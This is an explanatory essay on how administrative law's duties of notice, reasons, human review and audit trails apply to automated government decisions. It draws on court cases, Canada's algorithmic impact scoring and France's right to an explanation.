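# Automated government decisions: matching explanation to harm and keeping human review of contested cases

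## What public bodies owe people when a decision is automated

A public body's decision about a person is automated when software makes it or materially shapes it, whether by following rules that people wrote or by applying a model derived from data. Such decisions include who gets a benefit, a visa, a tax bill or a fraud notice. Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency* cites a 2020 survey in which 45 percent of 142 US federal agencies had experimented with machine learning, and governments elsewhere use it in welfare, immigration, tax and child protection.

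Administrative law, which governs how officials treat individuals, has long given people notice of decisions about them, reasons, a chance to respond, and someone to appeal to. One way to extend these protections to automated decisions is to require public bodies to give fuller explanations for decisions that can do more harm, refer contested decisions to an official who can change them, and keep a record of every decision that someone else can check. These safeguards take time and money, which reduces the savings that public bodies usually buy the software to achieve.

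### One refusal, from notice to court

In an invented case, Marta, an office cleaner, applies for a rent benefit for people who earn less than 1,500 euros a month. Her employer pays her 840 euros every four weeks, so once a year two of her thirteen paydays fall in the same calendar month. She applies in that month. The benefit office's software takes both payments from payroll records, compares the total of 1,680 euros with the limit and refuses her application without any official looking at the file.

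Marta then gets notice, a letter telling her that the office has refused and how long she has to object. If the only reason it gives is "income above the limit", she can do little except protest that she has never earned that much. If it lists two payments with their dates, their total and the limit, she can quickly spot the mistake.

Marta asks the office to reconsider, which makes hers a contested case. She now needs human review by an official with the power, information and time to change the result. An official who can only rerun the program will get 1,680 again. Suppose the official can change the result but upholds it, reasoning that income belongs to the month in which it arrives. Marta then goes to a tribunal, an independent body that hears evidence and can replace the office's decision with its own. The tribunal needs an audit trail, the stored record of data, rules, output and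 human actions from which it can reconstruct the decision. Without one, it has only Marta's payslips and an unexplained refusal. A court comes last and usually decides only whether the office acted lawfully (here, whether the statute lets the office count paydays at all), mostly without re-examining the facts. If Marta wins there, everyone whose employer pays every four weeks has the same complaint.

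The U.S. Supreme Court described a real version of this ladder, without software, in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about disability benefits. Before stopping a payment, a state agency sent the beneficiary its tentative assessment, its reasons and a summary of the evidence, and invited a response. Anyone who disagreed with the final decision could ask for a fresh reconsideration, usually by different staff, then a hearing before an administrative law judge, then a discretionary review by an appeals council, and then court review. Reviewers reversed 12.2 percent of all denials. About three quarters of those reversals came at reconsideration, where the median wait was two months, compared with ten or eleven for a hearing. A reversal did not always mean the original decision was mistaken, because beneficiaries could add evidence during the process and doctors carried out new examinations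 in 30 to 40 percent of the appealed cases.

### Rules, models and two sorts of explanation

Marta's refusal came from fixed-rule software. Someone wrote a rule, a programmer coded it, and the program applied it badly, but in a way people could follow. A learned model instead finds patterns in a large set of past cases and uses them to make a prediction about a new one, typically a probability or a score. Such a model can contain millions of parameters, and Strandburg (2019), in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools*, attributes the difficulty of explaining it to the many inputs it combines in complicated ways. If a learned model had marked Marta's application as probable fraud, the office might have known little more than her score.

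Automated decisions also differ in how much a person does. In a solely automated decision, like Marta's, nobody takes a meaningful part before the decision takes effect. In an assisted decision, an official decides using a score, ranking, summary or recommendation from software. The same model can serve both kinds of decision since, as Pamuk notes, an agency can feed a score into an automatic rule or give it to an official as advice. Human involvement is the official's part before the decision, and human review happens afterwards. An override occurs when an official replaces the system's result with a different one. These distinctions are harder to apply in an office where one person signs off two hundred scored files a day. In *What's in the Box?*, Olsen, Slosser and colleagues (2019) address the concern that officials will become a rubber stamp, and argue that involving a person somewhere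 in the process does not discharge the duty to explain. That seems right, since an official's countersignature would not have helped Marta understand her letter.

Explanations can also be general or individual. A general explanation is a published account of how a system works and what it takes into account. An individual explanation tells one person why their case came out as it did, which is what Marta needed. An auditor or a legislator needs the general kind, because nobody can tell from a single refusal letter that the payday fault affects thousands of people. Strandburg adds that officials inside the system, whom most of the debate leaves out, need explanations too. They set its goals, write its criteria and apply them, and they cannot coordinate if none of them understands the tool.

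A government can also fail to explain both the individual decision and the system behind it. In March 2025 the US State Department announced that it would use an AI tool to search foreign students' social media for support for designated terrorist groups, and revoke visas based on what it found. According to press reports that Pamuk cites, it had revoked 1,400 visas within about six weeks. The students saw no evidence or grounds, and the public got no account of how the tool worked. Pamuk's remedy is to justify the whole system in political terms that ordinary people can argue with. Pamuk is wary of individual explanations that only tell people what to change about themselves to be approved. That wariness is fair where the rule itself is in doubt, but it would not have helped Marta, who accepted the income limit and wanted somebody to count her wages properly.

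### More at stake, more procedure

Long before governments automated decisions, courts developed the principle that procedural protections should increase with the stakes, in cases about bad decisions made by people. The leading Canadian case is *Baker v. Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration)* (1999). Mavis Baker came from Jamaica as a visitor in 1981, stayed on without status, worked for eleven years as a live-in domestic worker and had four children in Canada. Facing deportation, she asked to stay on humanitarian grounds. The refusal letter gave no reasons. When her lawyer asked for some, the department handed over the notes of the junior officer who had recommended refusal.

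Canada's Supreme Court listed five considerations that determine how much procedure fairness requires: how closely the process resembles a court's; the statutory scheme, including whether the person can appeal; the importance of the decision to those it affects; any expectations created by the authority's promises or regular practice; and the agency's own choice of procedure. The list is not exhaustive. The Court said that the greater a decision's impact on a person's life, the more stringent the protections must be. It also held that fairness sometimes requires a written explanation, for instance where the decision matters greatly to the person or where a statute gives a right of appeal. This departed from the older common-law position that officials had no general duty to explain their decisions.

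The Court then accepted the junior officer's notes as the reasons for the decision. This was a concession to busy offices, but Baker won because of what the notes contained. The officer had written the number of her children in capitals, called her case an indictment of the system, and predicted, despite her psychiatrist's letter, that she would burden the welfare system for life. The Court held that a reasonable observer would see bias. The case is a strong argument for keeping records, because the trial judge had treated the same notes as unimportant and had presumed good faith when the officer who made the decision gave no reasons.

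In *Canada v. Vavilov* (2019), the Supreme Court of Canada considered what the reasons for a decision must contain. A registrar had cancelled the citizenship certificate of a man born in Toronto to parents who turned out to be Russian spies, and the Court found the decision unreasonable. Ruel (2021) stresses in *The Review of Procedural Fairness Post-Vavilov* that judges still assess the fairness of a procedure and the merits of a decision separately. After *Vavilov*, the stakes count in both. The Court held that where a decision affects someone severely, "the reasons provided to that individual must reflect the stakes", and it named threats to life, liberty, dignity and livelihood. The decision maker must then explain why such a harsh result best serves what the legislature intended.

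The Court also said that officials need not answer every argument, because that would paralyse them, and that in many cases they owe no formal reasons at all. Mondaq's *Reasonableness Prevails but It's Starting to Look Like Correctness*, a practitioners' note on the later *Mason v. Canada*, advises decision makers to address every relevant argument expressly. That is stricter than the wording of *Vavilov* and may reflect lawyers' caution. *Vavilov* did not concern software, but it implies that a score and a template paragraph cannot show that anyone considered how losing a livelihood would affect the person concerned.

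American courts reach a similar place by way of costs. Eldridge had drawn disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 the state agency sent him a questionnaire, read reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and stopped the payments. He sued for a hearing before the cut-off, which the Court had granted to welfare recipients in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). The U.S. Supreme Court refused, and set out three factors that courts have weighed ever since:

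- the private interest that the official action affects;
- the risk that the existing procedure will take it away wrongly, and the probable value of further safeguards;
- the government's interest, including the money and administrative effort that those safeguards would cost.

Eldridge lost on all three factors. Disability benefits do not depend on need, and a beneficiary who wins later gets back pay. The decision is based mostly on written medical reports, so a hearing adds little. Holding hearings on demand, and paying benefits in the meantime, would cost money that might otherwise go to deserving claimants.

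The Court's reasoning resembles a cost-benefit calculation, though the Court did no arithmetic. Let *L* be the loss from a wrongful decision, Δ*p* the amount by which a safeguard reduces the chance of error, and *C* the safeguard's cost per case. The safeguard is worth having when Δ*p* × *L* is greater than *C*.

For example, to use invented figures, if a hearing before every 60-euro parking fine issued by a camera cut the error rate from 2 percent to 1, it would save an average of 60 cents a case, which is less than any hearing costs. A photograph sent with the fine costs almost nothing and lets the driver see at once if the camera misread the plate. The driver should therefore get the photograph, an address for objections and a refund if the objection succeeds.

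Suppose a woman cannot get out of bed alone, and software that converts an assessor's answers into weekly hours of home care cuts hers from 40 to 20. If a wrongful cut would cause a loss of 50,000 euros (from a fall, sores or a move to a nursing home), and a full explanation and a visit beforehand would lower the chance of error by five percentage points, the safeguard is worth 2,500 euros. The visit costs perhaps 150 euros, and continuing the disputed hours during the review costs about 500 a week. The safeguard is therefore worth its cost if the review takes three weeks, but not if it takes three months. This is a better reason to review quickly than to cut first and check later, because missed weeks of care can't be given back as money can. *Goldberg* rested on a similar concern, that a welfare recipient may lose the means to live while waiting.

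### What counts as harm

*L* combined four things there. Severity is how much a person loses. Reversibility is whether anyone can put it right afterwards. Duration is how long the loss lasts, which the public body partly controls. The U.S. Supreme Court counted the length of a wrongful deprivation as part of the harm, and in Eldridge's programme more than a year passed between the cut-off and a decision after a hearing. The fourth is the number of people affected, which a court looking at one claimant easily misses.

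A severe harm can affect one person, and a minor one can affect thousands. The payday fault costs Marta, say, 300 euros, which the office can repay, but it affects every claimant on four-weekly wages. The home-care cut may be a single assessor's mistake, catastrophic for one woman and irrelevant to everyone else. A severe individual loss calls for an individual explanation and an official who will go and look. A small loss repeated across thousands of people calls for a general explanation and somebody who tests the program, because an elaborate procedure for each person would cost too much. Anyone who reduces harm to a single grade, as Canada's federal government does with its impact levels I to IV, has to decide how to weigh severity against the number of people affected.

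### The argument for equal reasons

Some people hold that a public body owes everyone the same reasons, rather than explanations that vary with harm. This principle is stronger than it first looks.

The size of a loss depends on what a person has. In the figures put to the Court in *Mathews*, the families of disabled workers had mean liquid assets of $4,862, but the median was $940. For half of these families, one bad month could use up most of what they had. A 60-euro fine is a hardship for some drivers and barely noticeable to others, but a system that grades harm by type of decision sends both the same letter with little explanation.

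Worse, the body grading the harm cannot predict it. The majority in Mathews v. Eldridge thought a disabled worker's need was likely to be less than a welfare recipient's. Justice Brennan, dissenting, called this speculative and noted that the lender had reportedly foreclosed on the Eldridge home, creditors had repossessed the furniture, and the parents and children had slept in one bed. Back pay does not undo such harm. The majority answered that procedural rules are based on typical cases, not rare exceptions. That is a defensible way to run a programme, but the exceptional claimant suffers the harm and needs reasons to show that the case is exceptional.

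European law offers some support. Olsen and colleagues find a duty to give reasons, in one form or another, in most legal systems. They say that giving reasons shows that a decision is lawful, makes officials test the facts against the law, and gives an appeal body something to examine. These purposes still apply when the sum is small. Olsen and colleagues themselves argue for the same threshold of explanation for human and automated decisions, not for minor and serious ones, and they object to any stricter rule for software. But they consider an explanation sufficient if it refers to the law and to the facts that matter under it, and that test would suit a parking fine as well as a refusal of care.

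The usual objection is cost. *Baker* records the concern that a duty to give reasons causes expense and delay and may make officials less candid. For fixed-rule software, this objection has lost most of its force, because a program that has just compared 1,680 with 1,500 can print both numbers for everyone at almost no extra cost. It keeps some force for learned models, because a truthful account of a score is hard to produce however much an agency spends. It keeps nearly all its force for human review, where each case takes an official an afternoon. I think most readers would therefore agree that the argument for equality justifies a basic individual explanation, but not anything that needs a person's time.

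### Citron's demand for notice and audit trails

Danielle Keats Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) was the first full account of what automation does to these protections. Citron argued that computers, which had once helped officials apply rules, had become the primary decision makers, ending people's health cover and food assistance with little or no human involvement. Systems in California and Texas had stopped benefits without prior notice. Programmers were also making rules, as when Colorado's benefits system prompted caseworkers to say whether a homeless applicant was a "beggar", a question with no basis in federal or state policy. Because the Colorado and Texas systems kept no audit trails, the agencies could not have given claimants proper reasons.

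Courts already required a hearing before a person's Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, was cut off. But Citron expected hearing officers to show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should make them doubt it. She proposed audit trails that record the facts and rules behind each step, warnings to hearing officers that the systems make mistakes, and a requirement that officers explain in detail any reliance on the computer's result.

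She also found a flaw in the *Mathews* balancing test. An expert who can analyse a benefits program costs far more than one claimant stands to lose, so a court weighing a single case will refuse the expense. That reasoning was sound for older safeguards. In *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), giving full hearings to nine pupils suspended for short periods would have meant paying for a hearing in every later suspension. A software fault, however, needs correcting only once. If an expert costs 20,000 euros and Marta's claim is worth 300, a court weighing her case alone will refuse to fund the expert. But if 5,000 other people paid every four weeks have the same claim, the expert's work protects 1.5 million euros.

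Citron wrote mainly about systems that run on encoded rules, and the audit trail she proposed lists the rules the program applied at each step. A learned model has no such list, but its audit trail can record the inputs, the model version and the score. That is enough for a tribunal to rerun the case, though a claimant could read all of it and still not know why the office refused her.

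## Canada: explanation and human involvement set by an impact score

Before it uses an automated system, Canada's federal government tries to measure the harm the system could do. Under its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a department that wants software to make decisions about people, or to help officials make them, must first complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The answers produce a score that places the system at one of four impact levels. The level determines what the department must explain and whether an official has to make the final decision. The department therefore assesses the stakes once, in advance, for everyone the system will affect, whereas the judges in *Baker* weighed how much one decision mattered to one woman.

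The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee that sets administrative rules for federal departments, launched the directive in March 2019, and new systems have had to comply since April 2020. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* lists amendments in 2021, 2023 and, after a fourth review, on 24 June 2025. The 2025 amendments were intended to make systems and their effects more transparent, hold senior officials more accountable, and improve testing and monitoring. They also introduced more detailed questions about systems, algorithms and impacts.

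### Which decisions the directive covers

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the directive covers both solely automated and assisted decisions. If an officer sees a score, a recommendation or just a summary that software has produced, the directive applies even though the officer decides. It applies regardless of the technology, so hand-written rules can qualify as well as a neural network. People have the same protection whatever their nationality, including visa applicants outside Canada.

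About 97 federal institutions must comply with the directive. The Canada Revenue Agency is excluded by its founding statute, so the directive does not cover its decisions about people's taxes. Systems that a department built or bought before April 2020 are also exempt until the department significantly changes them. National security systems have a general exemption, though the government asks departments to follow as much of the directive as they can without harming security. One aim of the fourth review was to reduce the number of excluded organisations, according to the Government of Canada's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*.

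For someone like Marta, the most important exclusion covers programs that only calculate or that apply plain criteria from a law or regulation. The guide's example is a program that limits a benefit to people aged 18 or over because a regulation clearly sets that age. The argument is that such a program replaces nobody's judgement, so there is little to assess. An income limit of 1,500 euros looks just as plain, but in Marta's case somebody had to decide which month a wage belongs to, and a programmer did so without noticing. A department could in good faith classify her refusal as arithmetic and owe her nothing under the directive. The general law of fairness would still apply, but there would be no published assessment, and no expert would have looked at the program before it refused her.

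### The duties at each level

The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), published in November 2024, shows the proposed wording next to the text then in force. The table sets out the duties in that draft. The text in force since June 2025 differs from the draft. For instance, the duty to consult departmental lawyers was 6.3.10 in the draft and is now 6.3.12.

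| Duty in the 2024 draft | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before the decision | Plain-language notice in every service channel | Plain-language notice in every service channel | The same notice, with directions to the general explanation | The same notice, with directions to the general explanation |
| Explanation | General explanation, published | General explanation, plus an individual one with every denial or regulatory action | As at Level II | As at Level II |
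| Human involvement | Software may decide; officials check quality and can override | Software may decide; officials check quality and can override | An official makes the final decision | An official makes the final decision |
| Peer review | None | At least one qualified expert | At least one qualified expert | At least two qualified experts |
| Approval | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head, the department's most senior official | Treasury Board |

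The general explanation has to cover the system's role, the data and its source, the criteria, the output, the main factors behind decisions, and the results of any audits. The individual explanation has to cover which factors mattered most in the person's case, for example by describing a decision tree or the weights in a score, and how officers used the result. Only people who receive an unfavourable decision get an individual explanation, which seems a sensible way to limit the work.

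The requirement for an individual explanation begins at Level II and does not increase at higher levels. Someone refused a modest grant and someone facing removal from the country get the same kind of explanation, and any difference has to come from the general law, where *Vavilov* requires reasons that reflect the stakes. Above Level II, the extra protection is human involvement: an official makes the decision, a more senior official approves the system, and staff receive recurring training in how it works. At Levels I and II the training can be general, although officials at those levels can also override the system.

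The step from Level II to Level III matters most because, from Level III up, officials must review the program's output for accuracy and appropriateness, and one of them must make the final decision. At Levels I and II, a program can refuse someone without any official reading the file.

The draft was stricter in several respects than the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which required no notice for Level I systems and no specific approval for systems at Levels I and II. The draft also removed the option to avoid a peer review by publishing the system's specifications in an academic journal. But it dropped the duty to release custom source code that the government owns.

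Neither version gives anyone a right to human review. The 2023 text requires departments to provide "any applicable recourse options", and the draft requires them to inform people of those options and ensure that they are timely, effective and easy to use. Both rely on some other law to create a way to challenge the decision. If a statute provides an appeal, the directive helps people find it. If the programme has only an informal complaints address, someone refused by a Level II system may never reach an official who can change the result. Canada has focused mostly on human involvement before the decision and has left recourse afterwards to each programme.

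### From 65 answers to a level

Under the current scoring in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, departments answer 65 questions about risk, each weighted by how much risk it introduces, for a maximum of 169 points. The examples in the last column come from the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025).

| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Share of total | Examples of what officials answer |
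|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 13.0% | Is there intense public scrutiny? Do disadvantaged groups use the service? |
| System | 9 | 17 | 10.1% | Who developed it? Is there a manual alternative? |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 8.9% | Is it a trade secret? Is it hard to explain? |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 4.7% | Does it concern health, social assistance, immigration, policing? |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 30.8% | How severe are the effects, how long do they last, and can anyone reverse them? |
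| Data | 16 | 55 | 32.5% | Is it personal? How secret is it? How many sources does it come from? |
| Total | 65 | 169 | 100% | |

A score of up to 25 percent of the maximum means Level I, 26 to 50 percent Level II, 51 to 75 percent Level III, and anything higher Level IV. Officials complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes live, and publish the second set of results. They must also update their answers on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

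Another 41 questions, worth at most 77 points, cover mitigation: whom the department consulted, how it checks its data and protects privacy, whether the system keeps an audit trail and produces reasons, and how people can challenge a decision. The department deducts 15 percent from its risk score if it earns at least 80 percent of those points, and nothing otherwise.

### A grave decision can stay at Level II

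A system with the worst possible answers about the decision and its impact, and no points for anything else, scores 8 + 52 = 60 out of 169, or 35.5 percent. That puts it at Level II, where the software may decide alone.

No real system would score zero everywhere else, and almost any program that handles applications gets points for using personal information. To reach Level III, the system would need 86 points, which means 26 more from the 109 available in the other four areas. A learned model from a private vendor that draws on several outside databases would probably reach that level, but a simple program that a department wrote itself and runs on its own tidy records might not.

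The home-care software from the earlier example, which halved a woman's weekly hours, could well be a program of the second kind if a federal department ran it. Experts wrote its rules, anyone can read them, and the department's own assessor supplies the answers. These features justify a lower score for the risk that the software is opaque or leaks data. But the woman cannot get out of bed alone, and losing twenty hours of care is just as dangerous for her whether or not the rules are readable.

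The opposite can also happen. A programme with maximum scores on data, system and algorithm alone would get 87 points, or 51.5 percent, which is Level III. In theory, an official would then have to make every final decision, even if the decisions hardly hurt anyone.

The Secretariat's account of the scheme offers the defence that the levels grade the impact of *automating* a decision, which depends on the setting and the data as well as on how the decision affects people. Secret data can leak, and a trade secret can prevent a department from explaining its decisions. A score that ignored such things would be a poor guide for someone managing a software project. The government says it consulted universities, civil society and public institutions when developing the questions, and wants each level's duties to be proportionate to impact.

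I don't think this defence quite works, because it uses one score for too many purposes. Adding up data risks and decision risks makes sense for deciding how senior an official should approve a system, but it makes much less sense for good data security to reduce a person's chance of having an official decide their case. In the 2023 version, the level descriptions covered only the effects of the decision, which at Level IV would often be "irreversible and perpetual". The 2024 draft brought the descriptions closer to the scoring by adding the setting, the type of technology and the data. The scoring could instead have had a floor, so that a system whose decisions are irreversible, or very harmful to health, could never fall below Level III.

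The questionnaire also treats the number of people affected rather oddly. Officials state what *proportion* of a programme's clients the system will cover, so a system that handles all of 300 applications gets the same answer as one that handles all of three million. The Secretariat advises departments to review their assessments more often when volumes are high, which would help to catch a fault like the one in Marta's case, but this doesn't change the department's obligations in the meantime.

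### What the mitigation discount buys

For example, a system with a raw score of 95, or 56 percent, is at Level III. If the department gets at least 62 of the 77 mitigation points, it deducts 15 percent of the raw score, or 14.25 points. The new score is 80.75, or 47.8 percent, which puts the system at Level II.

People the system refuses still get an individual explanation, and one expert still has to review the system. But a human no longer has to make the final decision, and an assistant deputy minister can approve the system without going to the deputy head. The same changes apply to any system with a raw score from 86 to 99.

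The discount can also lower a system's level at the other boundaries. A system with a raw score of 149, or 88 percent, drops from Level IV to Level III, so it no longer needs the Treasury Board's approval or a second expert. A system with a raw score between 44 and 49 drops from Level II to Level I, so the department does not have to provide individual explanations or obtain peer review. This is slightly absurd, because a department can earn mitigation points by planning to give people reasons, and those points can help release it from the duty to give them. The department would presumably still give reasons because it publicly said it would, but it could stop more easily than if it had a duty to give them.

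The discount has some justification. In the *Mathews* calculation, testing a system for bias and checking its data lower the chance of an error, so an additional safeguard prevents less harm. A department that does this work should get some credit, and the prospect of credit may persuade it to do the work. But the discount lets measures of one kind offset risks of another. Consultation counts for only 10 of the 77 points, so a department could consult nobody and still score above 80 percent. Privacy measures also earn points, although they do little to prevent a wrong refusal, and no amount of mitigation reduces the harm a wrong refusal does to the person who receives it.

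The sharp threshold makes things worse. A department with 61 mitigation points gets no reduction in its impact score, while one with 62 gets the full reduction, so an official just short of the threshold has a strong reason to find one more favourable answer.

Public Services and Procurement Canada, which manages federal employees' pay, assessed a prototype AI assistant for clearing a backlog of pay cases. Its published *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* puts the project at Level II, under an older version of the assessment tool.

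A system can also be rated at the lowest level without any discount. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for an employment insurance system give a raw score of 30, which meant Level I under an older version of the tool. The department therefore did not have to provide notice or arrange a peer review, and the software could make decisions without direct human involvement. Employment insurance pays people who have lost their jobs, so the field of a decision evidently does not determine the level. Under the 2024 draft, the same system would at least have required notice.

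### Unknown answers

When officials do not know the answer to a question, the Secretariat tells them to choose the option with the lowest score. Departments do their first assessment at the beginning of design, when there may be no model yet and nobody has tested anything, so officials will not know many of the answers. A low provisional score could then lead a team to plan too few safeguards.

The second assessment should correct this, since by then the system exists. But some of the questions officials must answer remain hard, such as whether biases in the training data could make discriminatory outcomes more likely. The 2025 wording lets them answer that they are unsure if they explain why. If they then follow the general instruction, a team that never looked for bias may score lower than one that looked and found some.

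A more cautious rule would give unknown answers the highest score until the answers are known. Departments would dislike it, because early drafts of harmless projects would come out at Level III or IV, and some might abandon useful software over a nearly meaningless score. But this objection applies mainly to the first assessment, since an answer that is still unknown by the second is itself a risk.

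### Visitor visas: two tools, one assessment

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada uses software on applications for temporary resident visas, which most visitors from countries without a visa exemption need. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes two separate tools.

The department has used the first, Chinook, since 2018. It gives officers a simplified view of a complicated application so that they can decide faster. Immigration lawyers and advocates object that some officers relied on this view without reading the full file and sent template refusals with reasons so generic that they seemed unconnected to the applicant's evidence. The department replies that Chinook is a Microsoft Excel tool, not AI, and that it makes no decisions.

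None of that would exempt Chinook from the directive under the scope guide, because coverage doesn't depend on whether a tool uses AI, and the guide's examples include summaries that officers use to decide eligibility. Chinook's age might well exempt it, though. Because it dates from 2018, the directive covers it only if the department has significantly modified it since April 2020, for instance by upgrading its analytical functions or using it for a new group of applicants. Routine maintenance doesn't count. A newer, less notorious tool would therefore need an assessment, while Chinook may not, despite the public controversy it caused.

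That newer tool is the Advanced Analytics Triage of Overseas Temporary Resident Visa Applications. It sorts applications by level of risk, which affects how officers process them and how quickly. It also makes some positive eligibility findings on straightforward applications, and officers do the rest of the work. The directive clearly covers the tool, since the guide lists triage by machine-defined criteria as an example.

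The department put its assessment on the Open Government Portal in January 2022, and the record last changed in January 2025. It has also published a peer review by the National Research Council, a federal research agency. This is much more disclosure than the foreign students whose visas the US State Department revoked received. The independence of one federal body reviewing another is open to question, but the directive allows it and the Council has the technical staff. A more serious weakness is that the department must consult an expert and publish the review or a summary, but this duty does not require it to follow the advice.

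Triage software that can approve applications but not refuse them benefits the people it approves quickly, but it can disadvantage the other applicants. If the software clears the easy cases, officers see only the applications that remain, and an officer who knows this may approach them with suspicion, even without seeing a score. The 2024 draft requires an individual explanation that tells a refused person how officers used the system's output. That explanation would be useful here if departments applied it to the sorting as well as to the decision.

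The questionnaire works less well for decisions about visas than for decisions about money. If a woman in Lagos is refused a visa to attend her sister's wedding in Toronto, she can apply again next month. An official completing the form could therefore reasonably describe the impact as "likely reversible", even though the wedding will have taken place by then.

### What applicants make of it

Das and colleagues compared the official account of the triage system with what applicants experience and found three mismatches. They examined the department's assessment and the National Research Council's review using a framework that divides public-sector automation into bureaucratic process, human discretion and the algorithm. They then used quantitative and qualitative methods to analyse applicants' Reddit discussions of Canadian immigration procedures.

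The official documents emphasise transparency and safeguards, but applicants could not tell from them how decisions were made, so they compared outcomes with strangers and tried to work out the criteria together. In earlier research that Das and colleagues cite, such explanations are called folk theories. If a theory is wrong, an applicant who acts on it may spend money on documents that no officer wanted.

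The second concerned place. The documents present one uniform procedure, but applicants' experience depended on their position in the international system of borders and visas. The current questionnaire asks whether officials have tested performance across characteristics such as race, ethnicity and language, but its examples do not include nationality, which is probably the first thing to check in visa decisions.

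The third finding was that the assessment did not adequately capture the harm that waiting itself did to applicants, including its effects on their families, work and plans. The form's questions support this finding. Officials state how long the effects of a decision could last, but no question in the impact section deals directly with how long people wait for one. Delay does appear earlier in the form, where slow service is a listed consequence of not using the system. The government therefore counts waiting as a harm when it argues for automation but hardly does so when it assesses impact, which is strange for a tool whose main function is to decide who goes first.

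The Reddit posts in the study cannot show that the triage system sorts people wrongly. People choose whether to post about their visas, and those who got a quick approval have less reason to. A person waiting in Dhaka also cannot know whether the triage system, Chinook or an officer's reading of the file caused the result. The posts are much better evidence about the general explanation, which is supposed to help people understand how a system works. If applicants turn to one another to find out, either they have not found the explanation or it doesn't cover what they want to know.

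Since July 2025 the department has sent officers' decision notes with refusal letters for some types of application. In *Baker* a lawyer had to ask for the notes, and their contents won the case. Sending them automatically gives refused applicants the officer's reasoning while there is still time to act on it. Visitors have no statutory appeal, so their main options are to reapply with better evidence or ask the Federal Court to review the refusal, and the notes help with both. They are likely to be more useful to an individual applicant than the whole published assessment.

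If an officer pastes a standard paragraph into the notes, the applicant gets the same generic reasons that lawyers complained about in the refusal letters. Officers also cannot record how the system sorted a file if nobody tells them, and withholding that information may be a deliberate protection against automation bias. The department could solve this by adding a line from the system's own record to the refusal letter after the officer has decided. The applicant would then know how the system had sorted the file, and that information would not have influenced the officer.

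### Who checks the score

The department that wants to use the system supplies every number in the assessment. The 2024 draft added a useful check by having peer reviewers examine the assessment as well as the software. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, from January 2025, requires review only at Levels II, III and IV. A department that scores its own system at Level I therefore avoids the one outside expert who might have disputed the score. This leaves the most damaging scoring errors unreviewed, because those are the ones that place a system with serious effects at the lowest level.

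The Treasury Board officials who oversee the tool call it a work in progress, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024). They have repeatedly revised its questions and scoring. Agencies as different as Veterans Affairs and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police have completed assessments.

Enforcement within government is fairly light. The 2023 directive's section on non-compliance allowed the Treasury Board to take any measure available under the Financial Administration Act. The draft left that section out, though the government-wide compliance framework it referred to is a separate document. The draft proposed more reporting instead. Before a system goes live, the responsible senior official would send the Secretariat a summary of how it is fair, effective and transparent. The Secretariat would monitor departments and publish an annual summary of what they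 report.

The government has also published an early version of a register of its AI systems. It compiled the register from existing sources, including impact assessments, requests under access-to-information law and answers to questions in Parliament. Published assessments alone evidently did not give a full list. Many AI systems have nothing to do with decisions about people and need no assessment, so the gap does not prove that departments were breaking the rules.

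Dividing the number of assessments by the number of systems in the register would not give a compliance rate, because the register includes AI systems that the directive does not cover, and the directive covers rule-based programs that are not AI. Calculating the rate would require a count of all the systems within the directive's scope, including old ones that departments have modified since 2020 and ones that they have decided only do arithmetic.

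## France and the European Union: a right to an explanation

France's Digital Republic Act of 2016 lets anyone who receives an individual decision that a public body made with the help of an algorithm ask what the algorithm did. The answer must cover the same items whether the decision concerns a bus pass or a disability allowance, whereas Canada's directive makes the explanation depend on a system's score. European Union law, which also applies in France, gives a right to an explanation only to people whose cases meet certain thresholds.

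### Four items for anyone who asks

The public body must first put a notice on the decision telling the person that an algorithm contributed to it. The person can then ask for details. In the Journal officiel's *Décret n° 2017-330 du 14 mars 2017* (2017), a decree printed in the official gazette, the government listed what the body must provide, in an intelligible form:

- how far, and in what way, the algorithm contributed to the decision;
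- the data it processed and where they came from;
- the parameters and, where relevant, their weights, as applied to the person's situation;
- the operations it carried out.

For Marta, the data would be two wage payments of 840 euros each from payroll records, the parameter would be the limit of 1,500 euros, and the operation would be adding up every payment that arrived in one calendar month. An ordinary refusal letter would probably leave out the operation, the only item that shows her that somebody chose to count wages by payday.

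The right covers assisted decisions as well as solely automated ones, and it doesn't require the software to be AI. Forteza's written question to a minister, *Transparence des algorithmes publics*, gives benefit claims, student grants and tax calculations as examples. A French office would therefore owe Marta an explanation of a program that a Canadian department could classify as arithmetic. Companies and associations also have the right, according to the government's guide on data.gouv.fr, *Les algorithmes publics*.

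This is close to the argument for equal reasons, but France keeps the cost down by giving explanations only to people who ask for them. The people least likely to ask are presumably those who find official letters hardest to understand. In Canada, by contrast, a person refused by a Level II system gets an individual explanation with the refusal.

### The 2018 ruling on self-learning systems

In 2018 France revised its data protection law and widened the power of public bodies to make decisions by algorithm alone. A group of senators challenged the law before the Constitutional Council, which rules on whether laws are constitutional. They argued that officials would give up their own judgement, and that a self-learning algorithm could apply rules nobody knew in advance.

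*Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (Conseil constitutionnel, 2018) upheld the law, but only because of the conditions attached to it. The public body has to define the rules and criteria beforehand. It can't use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin, in a solely automated decision. It can't rely on an algorithm alone if explaining how the algorithm works would reveal a legally protected secret. When someone asks the body to reconsider a decision, the new decision can't rest on the algorithm alone either. Canada's directive leaves this last protection to each programme. Even with it, an official with two minutes per file may still just confirm the algorithm's result.

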